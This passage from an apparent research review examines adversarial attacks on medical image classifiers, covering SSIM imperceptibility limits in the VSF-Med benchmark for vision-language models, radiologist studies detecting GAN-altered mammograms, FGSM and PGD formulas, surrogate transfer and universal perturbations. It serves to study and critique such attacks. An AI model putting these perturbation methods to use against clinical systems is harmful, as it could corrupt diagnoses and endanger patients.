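| Shading, α = 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Shading, α = 0.3 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Shading, α = 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.65 |

With the limit set at 0.85, noise on the middle patch fails once its standard deviation exceeds 6.7 grey levels. Shading at α = 0.3 passes, although it shifts the brightness by up to 38 levels in each direction and removes 30% of the contrast. The size of the change does not explain this difference, because noise with the same PSNR as shading at α = 0.1 (about 29 dB, averaged over the light and dark bands) scores only 0.76. A study that applies the same limit to both families of patterns has therefore not made them equally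 hard to see.

A radiograph's average score depends partly on how much of the frame is black background. The brightest band of the α = 0.1 grating raises a black region by about 25 levels, and the score there drops to 0.01. Noise of 5 on a black region gives a score of about 0.54 after clipping.

Wang and colleagues designed the structural similarity index to predict image quality, and they point out that a distortion can be clearly visible without being objectionable. They compared altered versions of a boat photograph that all had the same mean squared error. The brightened version scored 0.99, although every pixel had moved by about 14 levels. The contrast-stretched version scored 0.92. They describe its difference from the original as easy to see, but they considered its quality high because a simple adjustment would nearly restore the original. The compressed version scored 0.69.

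The question in attack studies is whether a viewer notices any change at all, not how good the image looks. Wang and colleagues tested the structural similarity index (SSIM) against human ratings of 344 images compressed with JPEG or JPEG2000, so those ratings offer little guidance on gratings or added noise. *Similarity and Quality Metrics for MR Image-to-Image Translation* (2024) reports that SSIM and PSNR respond too weakly to some distortions of MR images and too strongly to others, and recommends validation by human readers.

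### The grid search in VSF-Med

In VSF-Med's grid search, Sadanandan and Behzadan kept only settings that met an SSIM limit of 0.85 for the images and held the average loss of model performance "on clean cases" under 10%. They judged each setting's effectiveness by the relative rise in the model's total vulnerability score over its score on unaltered inputs.

Two language models, GPT-4o-mini and Claude, produce the vulnerability score by rating each answer from 0 to 4 on eight scales, for a total between 0 and 32. The scales include misinformation and effect on medical decisions. They also include breaches of confidentiality and refusal to answer, which a faint grating seems unlikely to cause. Because the search used the relative rise in the score, an increase from 2 to 3 counts as much as one from 10 to 15.

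The 10% condition is hard to interpret. Altering an image does not alter the model, so performance on unaltered images cannot change. Sadanandan and Behzadan may have meant performance on altered images with ordinary questions. In that case, the search excluded any pattern that did much harm to diagnostic accuracy, so the surviving patterns are weak evidence of how much harm such patterns can do.

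The descriptions of the SSIM limit also contradict each other. The method overview and the appendix require an SSIM of at least 0.85, but the detailed description of the image patterns requires a value "less than or equal to 0.85", with the stated aim of making the changes imperceptible. The second version is probably a slip, because an upper limit would guarantee a minimum amount of distortion.

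Neither version fits all of the published settings, so the settings cannot show which is correct. Hiding data in the least significant bits changes each pixel very little and scores above 0.95 on any of the patches above, which meets the lower limit but exceeds the upper one. Displaying those bits as a black-and-white image destroys nearly all resemblance to the radiograph, and the score falls close to zero, below the lower limit.

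For the formula to give at least 0.85, a patch's standard deviation must be at least 16 when the noise is 10, 33 when it is 20, and 50 when it is 30. A few strongly textured patches cannot make up for many smooth ones, because the score rises more slowly as texture increases. The average variance within the windows therefore has to reach the required level.

Histogram-equalised radiographs, like those in MIMIC-CXR-JPG, have high contrast, with a standard deviation of about 74 across the whole image. For noise of 10 to pass, about 5% of the total variance would have to lie within 11-pixel windows, which is plausible. The required share rises to 46% for noise of 30, which almost certainly fails at full size because most of the variation in a chest radiograph is between large regions, such as lung and heart.

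Noise of 30 could still pass if the software measured similarity after shrinking the image. The reduction to 224 pixels described earlier weakens it to 2.5 levels, which gives a similarity score of 0.98 on the example patch. Sadanandan and Behzadan do not state the image size at which they added the noise or the size at which they measured SSIM. They list all six strengths but do not report which ones remained after the search.

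An average score can also hide damage confined to a small area. A single opaque grey 32 × 32 tile on a 224 × 224 image affects at most 3.5% of the windows, so the image scores at least about 0.96 even if all those windows score zero. The tile therefore passes the lower limit anywhere in the image, even over the only nodule. A full grid of opaque tiles covers about half the image and would score below 0.7 on tissue like the example patch.

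Sadanandan and Behzadan did not test the 0.85 limit on human readers. They say it may need adjusting for other equipment and suggest that human viewers could help calibrate it.

### Does a larger change make an attack succeed more often?

In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026) tested whether optimised attacks succeed more often when the perturbation is more visible. They ran seven gradient-based attacks on seven networks at perturbation budgets of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 out of 255. Four of the networks were convolutional, the older design that CheXNet also uses, and three were vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate to one another. The images came from CheXpert and from three public collections of skin, retina and tissue images.

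Each attack used one network's gradients, or in one case the combined gradients of a whole family. Curl and colleagues then tested the altered images on every network of the same family, which gave 3,500 combinations of dataset, budget, attack, source and target.

The attacks' success rate hardly depended on the size of the change. Across the 16-fold range of budgets, the average success rate on convolutional networks stayed between 93% and 94% in white-box tests and between 75.5% and 79% in transfer tests. On transformers, it was at least 99.5% in white-box tests and about 92% in transfer tests. Over all combinations, success had little linear correlation with SSIM (−0.11), PSNR (−0.04) or Euclidean distance (0.03).

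The similarity measures, by contrast, agreed closely with one another. PSNR and Euclidean distance ranked the attacks in exactly opposite orders, which was inevitable because all the images had the same size, so one measure determines the other. SSIM and Euclidean distance had a correlation of −0.96, probably because all seven attacks produce similar fine-grained perturbations. These two measures would have agreed less if the comparison had included noise and gradual shading.

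Curl and colleagues conclude that success and distortion are separate properties of an attack, but their set-up offers another explanation. They used networks trained on ImageNet photographs, without medical training. Such a network has no output for pleural effusion, and a new, untrained output layer would only guess. They also counted every image misclassified after the perturbation as a success, even if the network had misclassified it before. One of the collections has nine types of tissue, so a network guessing evenly among them would be wrong on 89% of the images without any attack. This would leave the measured success rate little room to rise as the perturbation budget increased.

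The white-box rates exceed the transfer rates, so the attacks evidently had some effect. The white-box rates may be flat across perturbation budgets simply because an optimised attack on an undefended network already succeeds on nearly every image at the smallest budget. But the experiment doesn't show how success depends on perturbation size for a model that can actually read radiographs. Repeating it with medically trained networks, and counting only images they classified correctly before the attack, would be much more informative.

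### What human readers notice

The direct way to test whether people notice a change is to show it to them. In the best-documented medical experiment, *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (Zhou, Zuley and colleagues, 2021), five breast radiologists tried to tell real mammograms from altered ones. The study altered the images with a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network learns to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. The GAN inserted cancerous-looking tissue into normal mammograms and removed it from abnormal ones. A diagnostic model misclassified the altered versions of 251 (69%) of the 363 cases it had originally classified correctly.

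The radiologists first looked at 100 mammograms that they knew were real. In a second session they judged another 100 without knowing that all of these were real. In the third they judged 436 images, half of them altered, and could answer "real", "not real" or "unsure". For training, they then studied 100 altered images beside the originals and a picture of the difference. Finally, they judged 440 new images. The table gives their results before and after the training. A real image counts as "not accepted" if the radiologist answered "not real" or "unsure".

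| Reader (years in breast imaging) | Fakes spotted, before | Real images not accepted, before | Fakes spotted, after | Real images not accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (14) | 29% | 6% | 30% | 15% |
| 2 (13) | 51% | 35% | 65% | 51% |
| 3 (12) | 35% | 0% | 51% | 3% |
| 4 (7) | 71% | 6% | 70% | 5% |
| 5 (under 1) | 44% | 39% | 27% | 35% |

Zhou and colleagues report initial detection rates of 29% to 71%, but this range is misleading without the false alarm rates. Reader 5 spotted 44% of the fakes but also rejected 39% of the real images, which is hardly better than guessing. Reader 3 spotted fewer fakes but rejected no real images, so this reader's warnings would deserve far more trust.

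Zhou and colleagues write that training helped the four more experienced readers recognise fakes with little or no increase in the number of real images they rejected. That seems right for Reader 3. But after training, Reader 2 rejected 14 percentage points more fakes and 16 points more real images, which suggests that this reader became more willing to call any image fake without getting better at telling fakes from real images.

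Suspicion alone also causes false alarms. In the second session, three of the five readers accepted only 53% to 60% of the mammograms as real, although every mammogram was real. Zhou and colleagues had shrunk all the images, from as much as 4,096 × 3,328 pixels to 1,728 × 1,408, which may have made real ones look odd to readers used to full resolution.

The study does not measure how visible faint noise is, because the GAN changed the apparent anatomy. Zhou and colleagues argue that an expert may catch noise attacks more easily, even when the noise is invisible, because the model's wrong answer no longer matches what the expert sees. That protection depends on someone reading the image independently, and it is weaker when the finding is subtle enough that a radiologist might defer to the model.

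What experimenters tell radiologists can also change the outcome. For *CT-GAN* (2019), radiologists looked for cancer in CT scans in which software had inserted or removed tumours. When asked afterwards, none reported anything abnormal about the scans, except one who had noticed some noise where a tumour had been removed. In *Injecting and removing malignant features in mammography with CycleGAN* (2018), three radiologists knew from the start that a computer had modified some of the images, and before their second reading they also learned roughly which artefacts to expect. Not warning radiologists is closer to an ordinary working day, while warning them is a better test of whether the change is visible at all.

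Other experiments test whether a perturbation changes an expert's diagnosis. In *Now You See It, Now You Dont* (2021), a pathologist labelled 20 tissue images and their attacked versions without knowing the original labels. An expert may notice a strange texture and still reach the right diagnosis, so an unchanged diagnosis does not prove that the attack is imperceptible. With one reader and 20 pairs, the experiment could detect only a large effect.

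*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) surveyed people on the kind of faint noise that optimised attacks produce, though it used photographs of birds. Each participant judged 50 images: ten photographs, each shown unaltered and attacked at budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8 out of 255. A participant who always answered "altered" would be right 80% of the time, so detection rates from such a survey need to be read alongside the false-alarm rate on the ten unaltered images, as with the mammograms.

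Results from birds may not carry over to radiographs. *Securing the Diagnosis of Medical Imaging* (2024) reports that a budget of 0.02, or about 5 grey levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1, was already slightly visible on radiographs but almost undetectable on eye and tissue images. The comparison is informal, but a likely reason for the difference is masking, in which detail in an image hides nearby detail of similar fineness. Tissue slides are full of fine texture, whereas large parts of a radiograph are smooth.

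### Zoom, windowing and the display

The same perturbation can be invisible on one screen and obvious on another, because the eye's sensitivity to a pattern depends on how many of its cycles fit into a degree of the visual field, and that number can differ between screens. Sensitivity is highest at a few cycles per degree, poor for very broad patterns, and falls to zero at around 50 or 60 cycles per degree.

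The visibility of a perturbation depends on the size at which the image is displayed. A radiograph 2,688 pixels wide that fills 30 centimetres of a screen spans about 28 degrees of visual angle from 60 centimetres away. At that size, a checkerboard with one-pixel squares has 48 cycles per degree, close to the limit of vision. If the radiologist zooms in fourfold, it has 12 and is much easier to see. A grating of two cycles across the image has only 0.07 cycles per degree at full size, but it becomes easier to see in a thumbnail 3 centimetres wide, where it has 0.7.

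Zooming out also weakens noise that is independent from pixel to pixel if the viewing software averages neighbouring pixels. A reader who looks only at the whole image on a small screen may therefore miss noise that is clearly visible at full resolution.

A narrow contrast window makes a perturbation easier to see, as with the brain scan earlier, but SSIM calculated on the stored file does not account for the window. Visibility also depends on the monitor and the room lighting. Diagnostic displays follow a standard that makes equal steps in grey look about equally large, while an ordinary office screen or a bright room can hide differences in the darkest parts of an image.

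Researchers do not always control these conditions. The published methods for the study by Zhou and colleagues do not describe the monitors. *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis* had ten radiologists each read 720 breast examinations blurred to varying degrees, and let them choose their own equipment. Letting readers choose resembles practice more closely, but it makes a visibility threshold hard to reproduce.

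Small differences are also easier to find when a viewer can compare the attacked image with the original. In *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, the first authors judged visibility by viewing the two side by side. A radiologist normally has no unaltered copy, though earlier radiographs of the same patient may help.

If an attacker changes only the shrunken copy sent to the model, the radiologist still sees the original, and even an obvious perturbation goes unnoticed. Imperceptibility matters when the radiologist and the model receive the same altered file, or when someone checks the model's input.

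## What perturbations do to chest radiograph classifiers

Researchers have tested chest radiograph classifiers on images with added noise and on phone photographs of radiographs. Neither distortion depends on the model under test, so these experiments show how well a classifier works on poor images and are a much easier test than attacks that use the model's own gradient.

### Added noise

In *Evaluating the Impact of Radiographic Noise on Chest X-ray Semantic Segmentation*, Jiu, Nijjer and colleagues (2025) trained three networks on clean ChestX-ray14 radiographs to tell two diseases apart, such as pneumothorax (air around the lung) and atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue). They added noise to the test images and averaged the three networks' results.

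They simulated two sources of noise. For the detector's electronics they added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to 1.0 on the 0–1 scale, or about 25 to 255 grey levels. For the random arrival of photons they drew each pixel's photon count $P_{ij}$ from a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events, and rescaled it:

$$x'_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij}}{N}, \qquad P_{ij} \sim \text{Poisson}(N x_{ij})$$

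Here $N$ is the average number of photons that a fully bright pixel receives. It fell from 1,000, which Jiu and colleagues consider realistic for a low-dose image, to 10. In a mid-grey pixel, this noise has a standard deviation of about 6 grey levels when $N$ is 1,000 and 57 when $N$ is 10.

The table gives AUC without noise and at the strongest setting of each kind of noise. The last row averages three pairs of diseases that look less alike on a radiograph. Jiu and colleagues report the average drop for these pairs, and subtracting it from the average without noise gives the averages after noise.

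| Diseases to tell apart | No noise | Photon noise, $N$ = 10 | Gaussian noise, σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax and atelectasis | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Effusion and oedema (fluid in the lung tissue) | 0.74 | smaller drop, no figure given | 0.28 |
| Average of three more distinct pairs | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

Jiu and colleagues acknowledge that these are stress tests. Gaussian noise at σ = 1.0 turns about 62% of mid-grey pixels completely black or white. The Gaussian and photon noise columns are hard to compare because, in a mid-grey pixel, the strongest Gaussian noise is more than four times as strong as the strongest photon noise.

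Jiu and colleagues write that the average for the distinct pairs stayed well above chance, but the subtraction gives 0.52 and 0.50, which are at or very close to chance. Noise that merely erased the image would give an AUC of about 0.5, so the AUC of 0.28 means that the networks ranked most pairs of images the wrong way round. The noise probably pushed their scores in a direction that depended on the disease.

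The study gives no confidence intervals for these results. In a companion test of models that outline organs, moderate Gaussian noise (σ = 0.2) raised the overlap score for the heart from 0.86 to 0.93, so differences of several hundredths may be due to chance. Jiu and colleagues report the effect of milder noise on classifiers only in a graph. They also cite an earlier study of pneumonia detection in which Gaussian noise caused no significant drop in performance.

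### Photographs of radiographs

A phone picture of a monitor can contain real moiré, along with glare, blur and a tilted view. *CheXphoto* (Phillips, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2020) is a public collection of such pictures, made from CheXpert radiographs. A phone on a tripod took 10,507 automatically, and a physician took another 1,000 with a handheld phone. The team changed the room, the lighting and the monitor's colour or finish between batches.

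Phillips and colleagues also made two sets of synthetic photographs. One set changes only contrast and brightness. The other adds a patch of glare, overlays warped, semi-transparent parallel lines to imitate moiré, and then tilts the image, so a classifier's result on it can't be attributed to moiré alone. The published code can apply each effect separately, which would make it fairly easy to test them individually, but Phillips and colleagues did not test any classifiers.

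*CheXternal* (Rajpurkar, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) tested eight models from the public CheXpert competition, without retraining, on phone photographs of 668 radiographs. A physician photographed the radiographs on an ordinary monitor, holding the phone steady and spending at most five seconds on each. Some photographs showed moiré and slight glare. The models' average AUC fell by 0.016, from 0.871 to about 0.855.

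Kuo, Tsai and colleagues (2021), in *Recalibration of deep learning models for abnormality detection in smartphone-captured chest radiograph*, found much larger losses. They trained a DenseNet-121, the same type of network as CheXNet, on MIMIC-CXR and tested it on 1,759 photographs that three people took using eight phones and eight monitors. The table compares the two studies on the five findings they share.

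| Finding | Eight models, one photographer: original | photo | One model, several photographers: original | photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | 0.960 | 0.950 | 0.910 | 0.869 |
| Oedema | 0.926 | 0.917 | 0.893 | 0.786 |
| Atelectasis | 0.885 | 0.882 | 0.807 | 0.638 |
| Consolidation (air spaces filled with fluid) | 0.918 | 0.914 | 0.855 | 0.725 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.934 | 0.921 | 0.814 | 0.770 |
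| Average | 0.925 | 0.917 | 0.856 | 0.758 |

On these findings the average loss was 0.008 in one study and 0.098 in the other. The difference could come from the phones, the photographers, the models or the labels, which were assigned by radiologists for the *CheXternal* test set and by software for the other. The overall average of 0.871 in *CheXternal* is lower than the AUC for any of the five findings, so it probably includes others.

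The way people photograph radiographs seems to affect a classifier's performance. Kuo and colleagues also tested their model on photographs of 1,337 CheXpert radiographs, and its average AUC over six findings fell from 0.75 to 0.67. They then asked nine medical residents to photograph the same radiographs as if sending them to a radiologist, which is closer to real use, and the model's average AUC was 0.70.

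AUC also understates the drop in performance in *CheXternal*, because it ignores the threshold. The study's main measure was the Matthews correlation coefficient, which scores yes-or-no answers from −1 to 1, with 0 for guessing. On average, it fell from 0.570 on the original radiographs to 0.534 on photographs of them. For cardiomegaly it fell by 0.063, while AUC fell by only 0.013, so a threshold chosen on original radiographs probably suits photographs less well. Three of the eight models did significantly worse on the photographs than radiologists did on the original images.

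None of these experiments measures the effect of moiré alone. Kuo and colleagues simulated photographs with eight kinds of distortion, including moiré, and adjusted the simulation to resemble real photographs. After they retrained their model on these images, its average AUC on real MIMIC-CXR photographs rose from 0.77 to 0.84, but their main results do not separate the eight effects. *CheXphoto* includes 200 photographs of X-ray films on a light box, which could help isolate the effect of moiré because a film has no pixel grid to interfere with the camera's sensor.

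None of these studies tests a checkerboard either. The Moiré Attack of Niu and colleagues uses moiré fringes but optimises them against a model, so its success is weak evidence of what accidental fringes would do. The evidence so far on fixed patterns and chest classifiers mostly concerns noise and combined camera effects.

### Attacks that follow the gradient

Training a network requires a loss, a number that grows as the network's output moves away from the correct label. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image, $\nabla_x L$, has one entry per pixel, which is positive if making that pixel slightly brighter would increase the loss and negative if it would reduce the loss. Developers use the gradient with respect to the network's weights to reduce the loss during training, while an attacker uses $\nabla_x L$ to change the image so that the loss increases.

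The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, does this in one step:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\big)$$

Here $f$ is the network, $y$ is the correct label, and the sign function keeps only the direction of each pixel's gradient. Suppose the budget is 2 grey levels. A pixel at 100 with a gradient of −0.3 goes down to 98, and a neighbour at 100 with a gradient of +0.001 goes up to 102. Every pixel with a non-zero gradient changes by the full 2 grey levels, however small its gradient.

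FGSM assumes that the gradient stays the same along the way, which is only roughly true in a real network. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Madry and colleagues proposed for attacks in 2017, takes small steps of size α and recalculates the gradient after each:

$$x^{(k+1)} = \text{clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\Big(x^{(k)} + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x^{(k)}), y)\big)\Big)$$

If a pixel has changed by more than ε from its original value, the clip function moves it back to the limit. With ε = 0.02 and a step size of 0.01, a pixel that keeps moving in the same direction reaches its limit after two steps. The remaining steps mainly adjust pixels whose gradient has changed sign.

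Both methods need a network's gradient, so they are white-box attacks on that network. A black-box attacker can take the gradient from another network, called a surrogate, and rely on the perturbation transferring to the target.

### Why a tiny aligned change can beat visible noise

For the linear classifier in the first section, an aligned change moved the score 224 times as far as a typical random one. The ratio follows from the formula for the score, $z = \sum_k w_k x_k$, where $w_k$ is the weight of pixel $x_k$. FGSM produces the aligned change, while the typical effect of random signs is the square root of the sum of the squared contributions:

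$$|\Delta z|_{\text{aligned}} = \varepsilon \sum_k |w_k|, \qquad |\Delta z|_{\text{random}} \approx \varepsilon \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_k w_k^2}$$

With $n$ pixels and weights of equal size $a$, these are $\varepsilon n a$ and $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}\,a$, so the ratio is $\sqrt{n}$.

Suppose each weight has a size of 0.00001 per grey level, and a radiograph has a pneumonia score of 0.4, or a probability of 0.60. Changing every pixel by one grey level in the direction that lowers the score reduces it by 50,176 × 0.00001, or about 0.50. The score falls to −0.10 and the probability to 0.475, so the label flips. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 30 grey levels would make the image look very grainy, but it typically moves the score by only 224 × 30 × 0.00001, or 0.07. The probability stays between about 0.58 and 0.61, and the label remains "pneumonia".

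The ratio shrinks if the weights differ in size. It is about 179 for normally distributed weights, and it would be 10 for a classifier that relied equally on only 100 pixels. Tiny changes are therefore effective because the score depends a little on each of very many pixels. Real networks are not linear, so the calculation doesn't predict how far a particular model's score will move, and aligned and random changes have to be compared on trained networks.

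### The shuffled-noise control

Bortsova and colleagues made that comparison in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, using radiographs, retinal photographs and microscope images of lymph nodes. For the radiographs, they trained Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121 networks on ChestX-ray14 images of 256 × 256 pixels, with outputs for 14 findings and "no finding". The attacker could not query the target model and relied on a surrogate. PGD took 20 steps of 0.01 on a pixel scale from −1 to 1.

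The control was the shuffling described in the previous section, which keeps a perturbation's size but changes its arrangement. After shuffling, an FGSM perturbation is essentially the random-sign noise from the linear example.

The table gives the AUC on 25,596 test radiographs, averaged over every combination of the two network types as target and surrogate. Without perturbation, the average was 0.75.

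| ε (−1 to 1 scale) | Grey levels (0–255) | FGSM | FGSM, shuffled | PGD | PGD, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.3 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 0.02 | 2.6 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| 0.03 | 3.8 | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| 0.04 | 5.1 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| 0.05 | 6.4 | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.74 |
| 0.06 | 7.7 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.74 |

At a budget of 2.6 grey levels, FGSM removed most of the networks' ability to rank radiographs, while a shuffled version of the same perturbation had no measurable effect. Random changes of nearly 4 grey levels in each pixel did not change the average AUC, which is good evidence that faint noise in general has little effect on these networks.

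Noise alone can reduce performance on some kinds of image. On the retinal photographs, shuffled FGSM noise at the largest budget lowered AUC from 0.86 to 0.73. Without this control, an experimenter would have attributed that loss to the attack.

Shuffling is a limited control because it destroys all structure in the perturbation, including any stripes or blotches. Co and colleagues found that structured textures do more damage to photograph classifiers than random noise, even when nobody optimises the textures for the image. Part of the attack's effect might therefore come from its texture rather than its match with a particular radiograph. Adding one patient's perturbation to another patient's image would separate these two effects.

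The table also shows that FGSM, which takes a single step, stopped improving beyond 5 grey levels, while PGD continued to improve. The effect is clearer when the target and surrogate are both Inception-v3. Bortsova and colleagues found that FGSM then reduced AUC to 0.41 at ε = 0.03, but only to 0.46 at twice that budget. PGD reduced it to 0.36 and 0.32 at the same two budgets. The larger single step probably overshoots, because the gradient at the original image is a poor predictor of how the loss changes that far away. At the smallest budgets, FGSM did slightly better than PGD, perhaps because it always changes every pixel by the full budget.

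An AUC of 0.32 is far below chance, as expected for a successful attack. The attacker raises the loss for each image's label, so images with a disease get lower scores and images without it get higher ones.

In a side-by-side comparison, the first authors could already see a subtle change on radiographs at ε = 0.02, or 2.6 grey levels, where SSIM was between 0.95 and 0.97. An SSIM limit of 0.85, as in VSF-Med, would have allowed FGSM up to ε = 0.03 and PGD up to ε = 0.05, both well above the level at which they saw a change.

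### How similar the surrogate must be

A network can start from ImageNet weights, as CheXNet did, which is called pre-training, or from random weights. Bortsova and colleagues attacked every combination of pre-trained and randomly initialised networks at ε = 0.02. Before the attack, the pre-trained networks had an AUC of 0.78 and the randomly initialised ones 0.75. The post-attack AUCs below are averaged over FGSM and PGD.

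| Target | Surrogate | Same architecture | Different architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | Pre-trained | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Pre-trained | Random start | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Random start | Pre-trained | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Random start | Random start | 0.48 | 0.64 |

Attacks transferred best between two pre-trained networks. When the surrogate and target had different architectures, the target's AUC under attack was 0.50 if both were pre-trained and 0.64 if neither was. On retinal photographs, attacks made with a pre-trained surrogate lowered the AUC of a pre-trained target with the same architecture from 0.94 to 0.00, meaning that the target ranked almost every pair of images wrongly. On lymph node images, however, attacks between networks of the same architecture transferred better when both were randomly initialised (AUC 0.41) than when both were pre-trained (0.61).

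Bortsova and colleagues noticed that the effect was larger where pre-training helped more. Pre-training raised the AUC on unattacked images by 0.08 for retinal photographs, by 0.03 for radiographs and not at all for lymph nodes. They suggest that networks which keep more of what they learned from ImageNet have more similar decision boundaries, the lines between images they would label differently. A perturbation that pushes an image over one network's boundary is then likely to push it over the other's. The explanation is plausible, but three collections are few to base a correlation on.

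Similarity between surrogate and target may not fully explain how well attacks transfer on radiographs. Perturbations made with a randomly initialised surrogate of a different architecture reduced the performance of pre-trained targets from 0.78 to 0.59 and of randomly initialised targets from 0.75 to 0.64. The surrogate shared no pre-training with either group, so the pre-trained targets may have lost more because they were somewhat more fragile.

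The attacker's training data matters too. Bortsova and colleagues split the patients into two equal halves and trained the target on one of them. Attacks from a randomly initialised surrogate with the same architecture reduced the target's AUC to 0.48 when the surrogate was trained on the same half, 0.56 when trained on the other half, and 0.59 when trained on only part of the other half. With a surrogate of a different architecture, the corresponding AUCs were 0.64, 0.65 and 0.69, so the data made little further difference.

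The middle one of those last three figures is perhaps the most realistic for an outsider. With a different architecture, different patients and no shared pre-training, the attack lowered the target's AUC by 0.10, about as much as phone photographs lowered that of Kuo and colleagues' model without any attack. The models and labels differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that an uninformed attacker may do no more harm than a phone photograph. An attacker who knows that the target began as a common pre-trained network can do far more.

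The attack lowered AUC only from 0.64 to 0.63 for targets trained from random weights on about 4,000 radiographs. These networks classified radiographs poorly even without the attack, so they had little performance to lose. Pre-trained targets with the same small training set fell from 0.69 to 0.58 under attack from a pre-trained surrogate of the same architecture.

### Are medical classifiers easier to attack?

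Finlayson and colleagues brought the subject to wide attention in 2018 and 2019. As Bortsova and colleagues recount, the argument was both economic and technical. Someone paid according to the diagnosis, such as a provider billing an insurer, has a reason to change what a model reports. The technical concerns included insecure hospital systems and highly standardised images. Standardisation presumably helps an attacker because a method that works on one radiograph is likely to work on others.

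Finlayson and colleagues successfully attacked classifiers of chest radiographs, retinal photographs and skin images in both white-box and black-box tests. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues found that white-box attacks were strong but transferred attacks were weaker, as described in the first section. In both studies, the surrogate was trained on the same data as the target. Bortsova and colleagues found that attacks transferred less well when the training data differed, so the transfer results in these two studies may exaggerate what an outsider without the hospital's images could achieve.

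Ma and colleagues (2021) claimed that medical models are easier to attack than models of everyday photographs. In their white-box tests, attacks on medical models came close to their maximum effect with much smaller perturbations. One proposed explanation, repeated in later work on chest radiographs, is that diagnosis depends on subtle textures and small differences in intensity, which a faint perturbation can easily disturb.

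Bortsova and colleagues have two objections. First, when they attacked without access to the target model, their perturbations became visible before reaching full effect, so the ease of white-box attacks may not carry over to this more realistic case. Second, the same perturbation budget is more visible on some kinds of image than on others. At ε = 0.02, the attack reduced AUC to about 0.56 on both radiographs and lymph node images, but Bortsova and colleagues could see the change only on the radiographs. A fair comparison between medical and everyday images would set the budget for each kind of image at the point where viewers begin to notice the change, then compare the damage. On the evidence so far, Ma and colleagues have shown that undefended medical classifiers fail under very small white-box perturbations, which is worrying, but it is much less clear whether these classifiers are easier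 to attack in practice than classifiers of everyday images.

### One perturbation for many images

FGSM and PGD calculate a new perturbation for every image. A universal perturbation is a single pattern $v$ that an attacker adds to any image. To find it, the attacker maximises the average loss over a sample of $m$ images:

$$\max_{\|v\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} L\big(f(x_i+v),\, y_i\big)$$

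A fair test of a universal perturbation uses images outside the sample used to compute it. Hirano and colleagues showed that universal perturbations work against medical image classifiers. These perturbations appeal to attackers because the heavy computation happens only once, before the patient's image exists.

The linear classifier helps explain why such a pattern can exist. Its weights are the same for every image, so the pattern $\varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}(w)$ raises every image's score by the same amount. Real networks have a different gradient for each image, but if those gradients have enough in common, a shared pattern can still move most scores in the same direction.

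A universal perturbation that adds 0.5 to every pneumonia score may make a linear classifier label many healthy patients as having pneumonia without changing its AUC. The perturbation also moves the scores of correctly labelled pneumonia cases further above the threshold. A universal attack on a linear classifier with two labels can therefore add false positives or false negatives, but not both at once. Scores from real networks don't shift so uniformly, but a universal perturbation that makes every image look diseased could still cause many false positives at the chosen threshold while barely changing AUC.

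Search can find a universal perturbation without using a gradient. The best single Perlin pattern that Co and colleagues found this way made a photograph classifier misclassify most images.

### A small audit from 2026

Gabriel and Yusuf (2026), in *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI*, designed their study of a DenseNet-121 with primary health centres in Nigeria in mind. They trained the network, starting from ImageNet weights, on 600 chest radiographs, 200 each of COVID-19, other pneumonia and normal lungs, and by the fifth pass it classified all of them correctly. They then tested it on 150 further images, 50 from each group, using a one-step white-box attack at 14 perturbation budgets up to 0.3.

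At ε = 0.021, the smallest budget, accuracy on the 150 images fell from 89.3% to 62.0%. The 95% interval for the lower figure is 54% to 70%, so the drop is much too large to be chance. In a second run at the same budget, accuracy was 61.3%, a difference of one image. Accuracy fell most on normal radiographs, from 78% to 42%, and the classifier labeled 24 of those 50 images as non-COVID pneumonia. Accuracy on COVID-19 images fell from 100% to 72%.

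The size of the perturbation is uncertain. Gabriel and Yusuf describe a budget of 0.021 as 2.1% of the full intensity range, or about 5 grey levels. But they also normalised the images by subtracting an average and dividing by a standard deviation of roughly 0.225. If the software added the perturbation after that step, the budget would be only about 1.2 grey levels. They call the perturbation imperceptible based on their own visual inspection, but did not test this on radiologists.

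Gabriel and Yusuf's attack was probably too weak to find the worst case. At ε = 0.3 accuracy fell to 34.7%, which they describe as complete collapse and which is about what guessing would give with three equally common labels. An effective white-box attack should push accuracy much lower than guessing, as the gradient attacks of Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues did, because it steers each image towards a wrong label. An attack with many steps might well have done the same here at a small budget. Accuracy also rose slightly, from 62% to 64%, when the budget doubled from 0.021 to 0.043, which may be chance or the same overshooting that limited FGSM on ChestX-ray14.

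Gabriel and Yusuf argue that scanner calibration, JPEG compression and poor network connections cause changes of a similar size, so clinical models may already be encountering perturbations that make them fail. Their experiment does not support this, because it had no random-noise control. Size is the wrong basis for the comparison, since shuffled noise of up to 7.7 grey levels lowered the AUC of Bortsova and colleagues' DenseNet-121 by only about 0.01 on radiographs. Ordinary artefacts could still cause errors, because compression errors are not random noise and a network trained on 600 images may be more sensitive than one trained on more than 40,000. Testing this would require adding those artefacts to the images and counting the errors.

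## What fixed patterns and artefacts do to vision-language models

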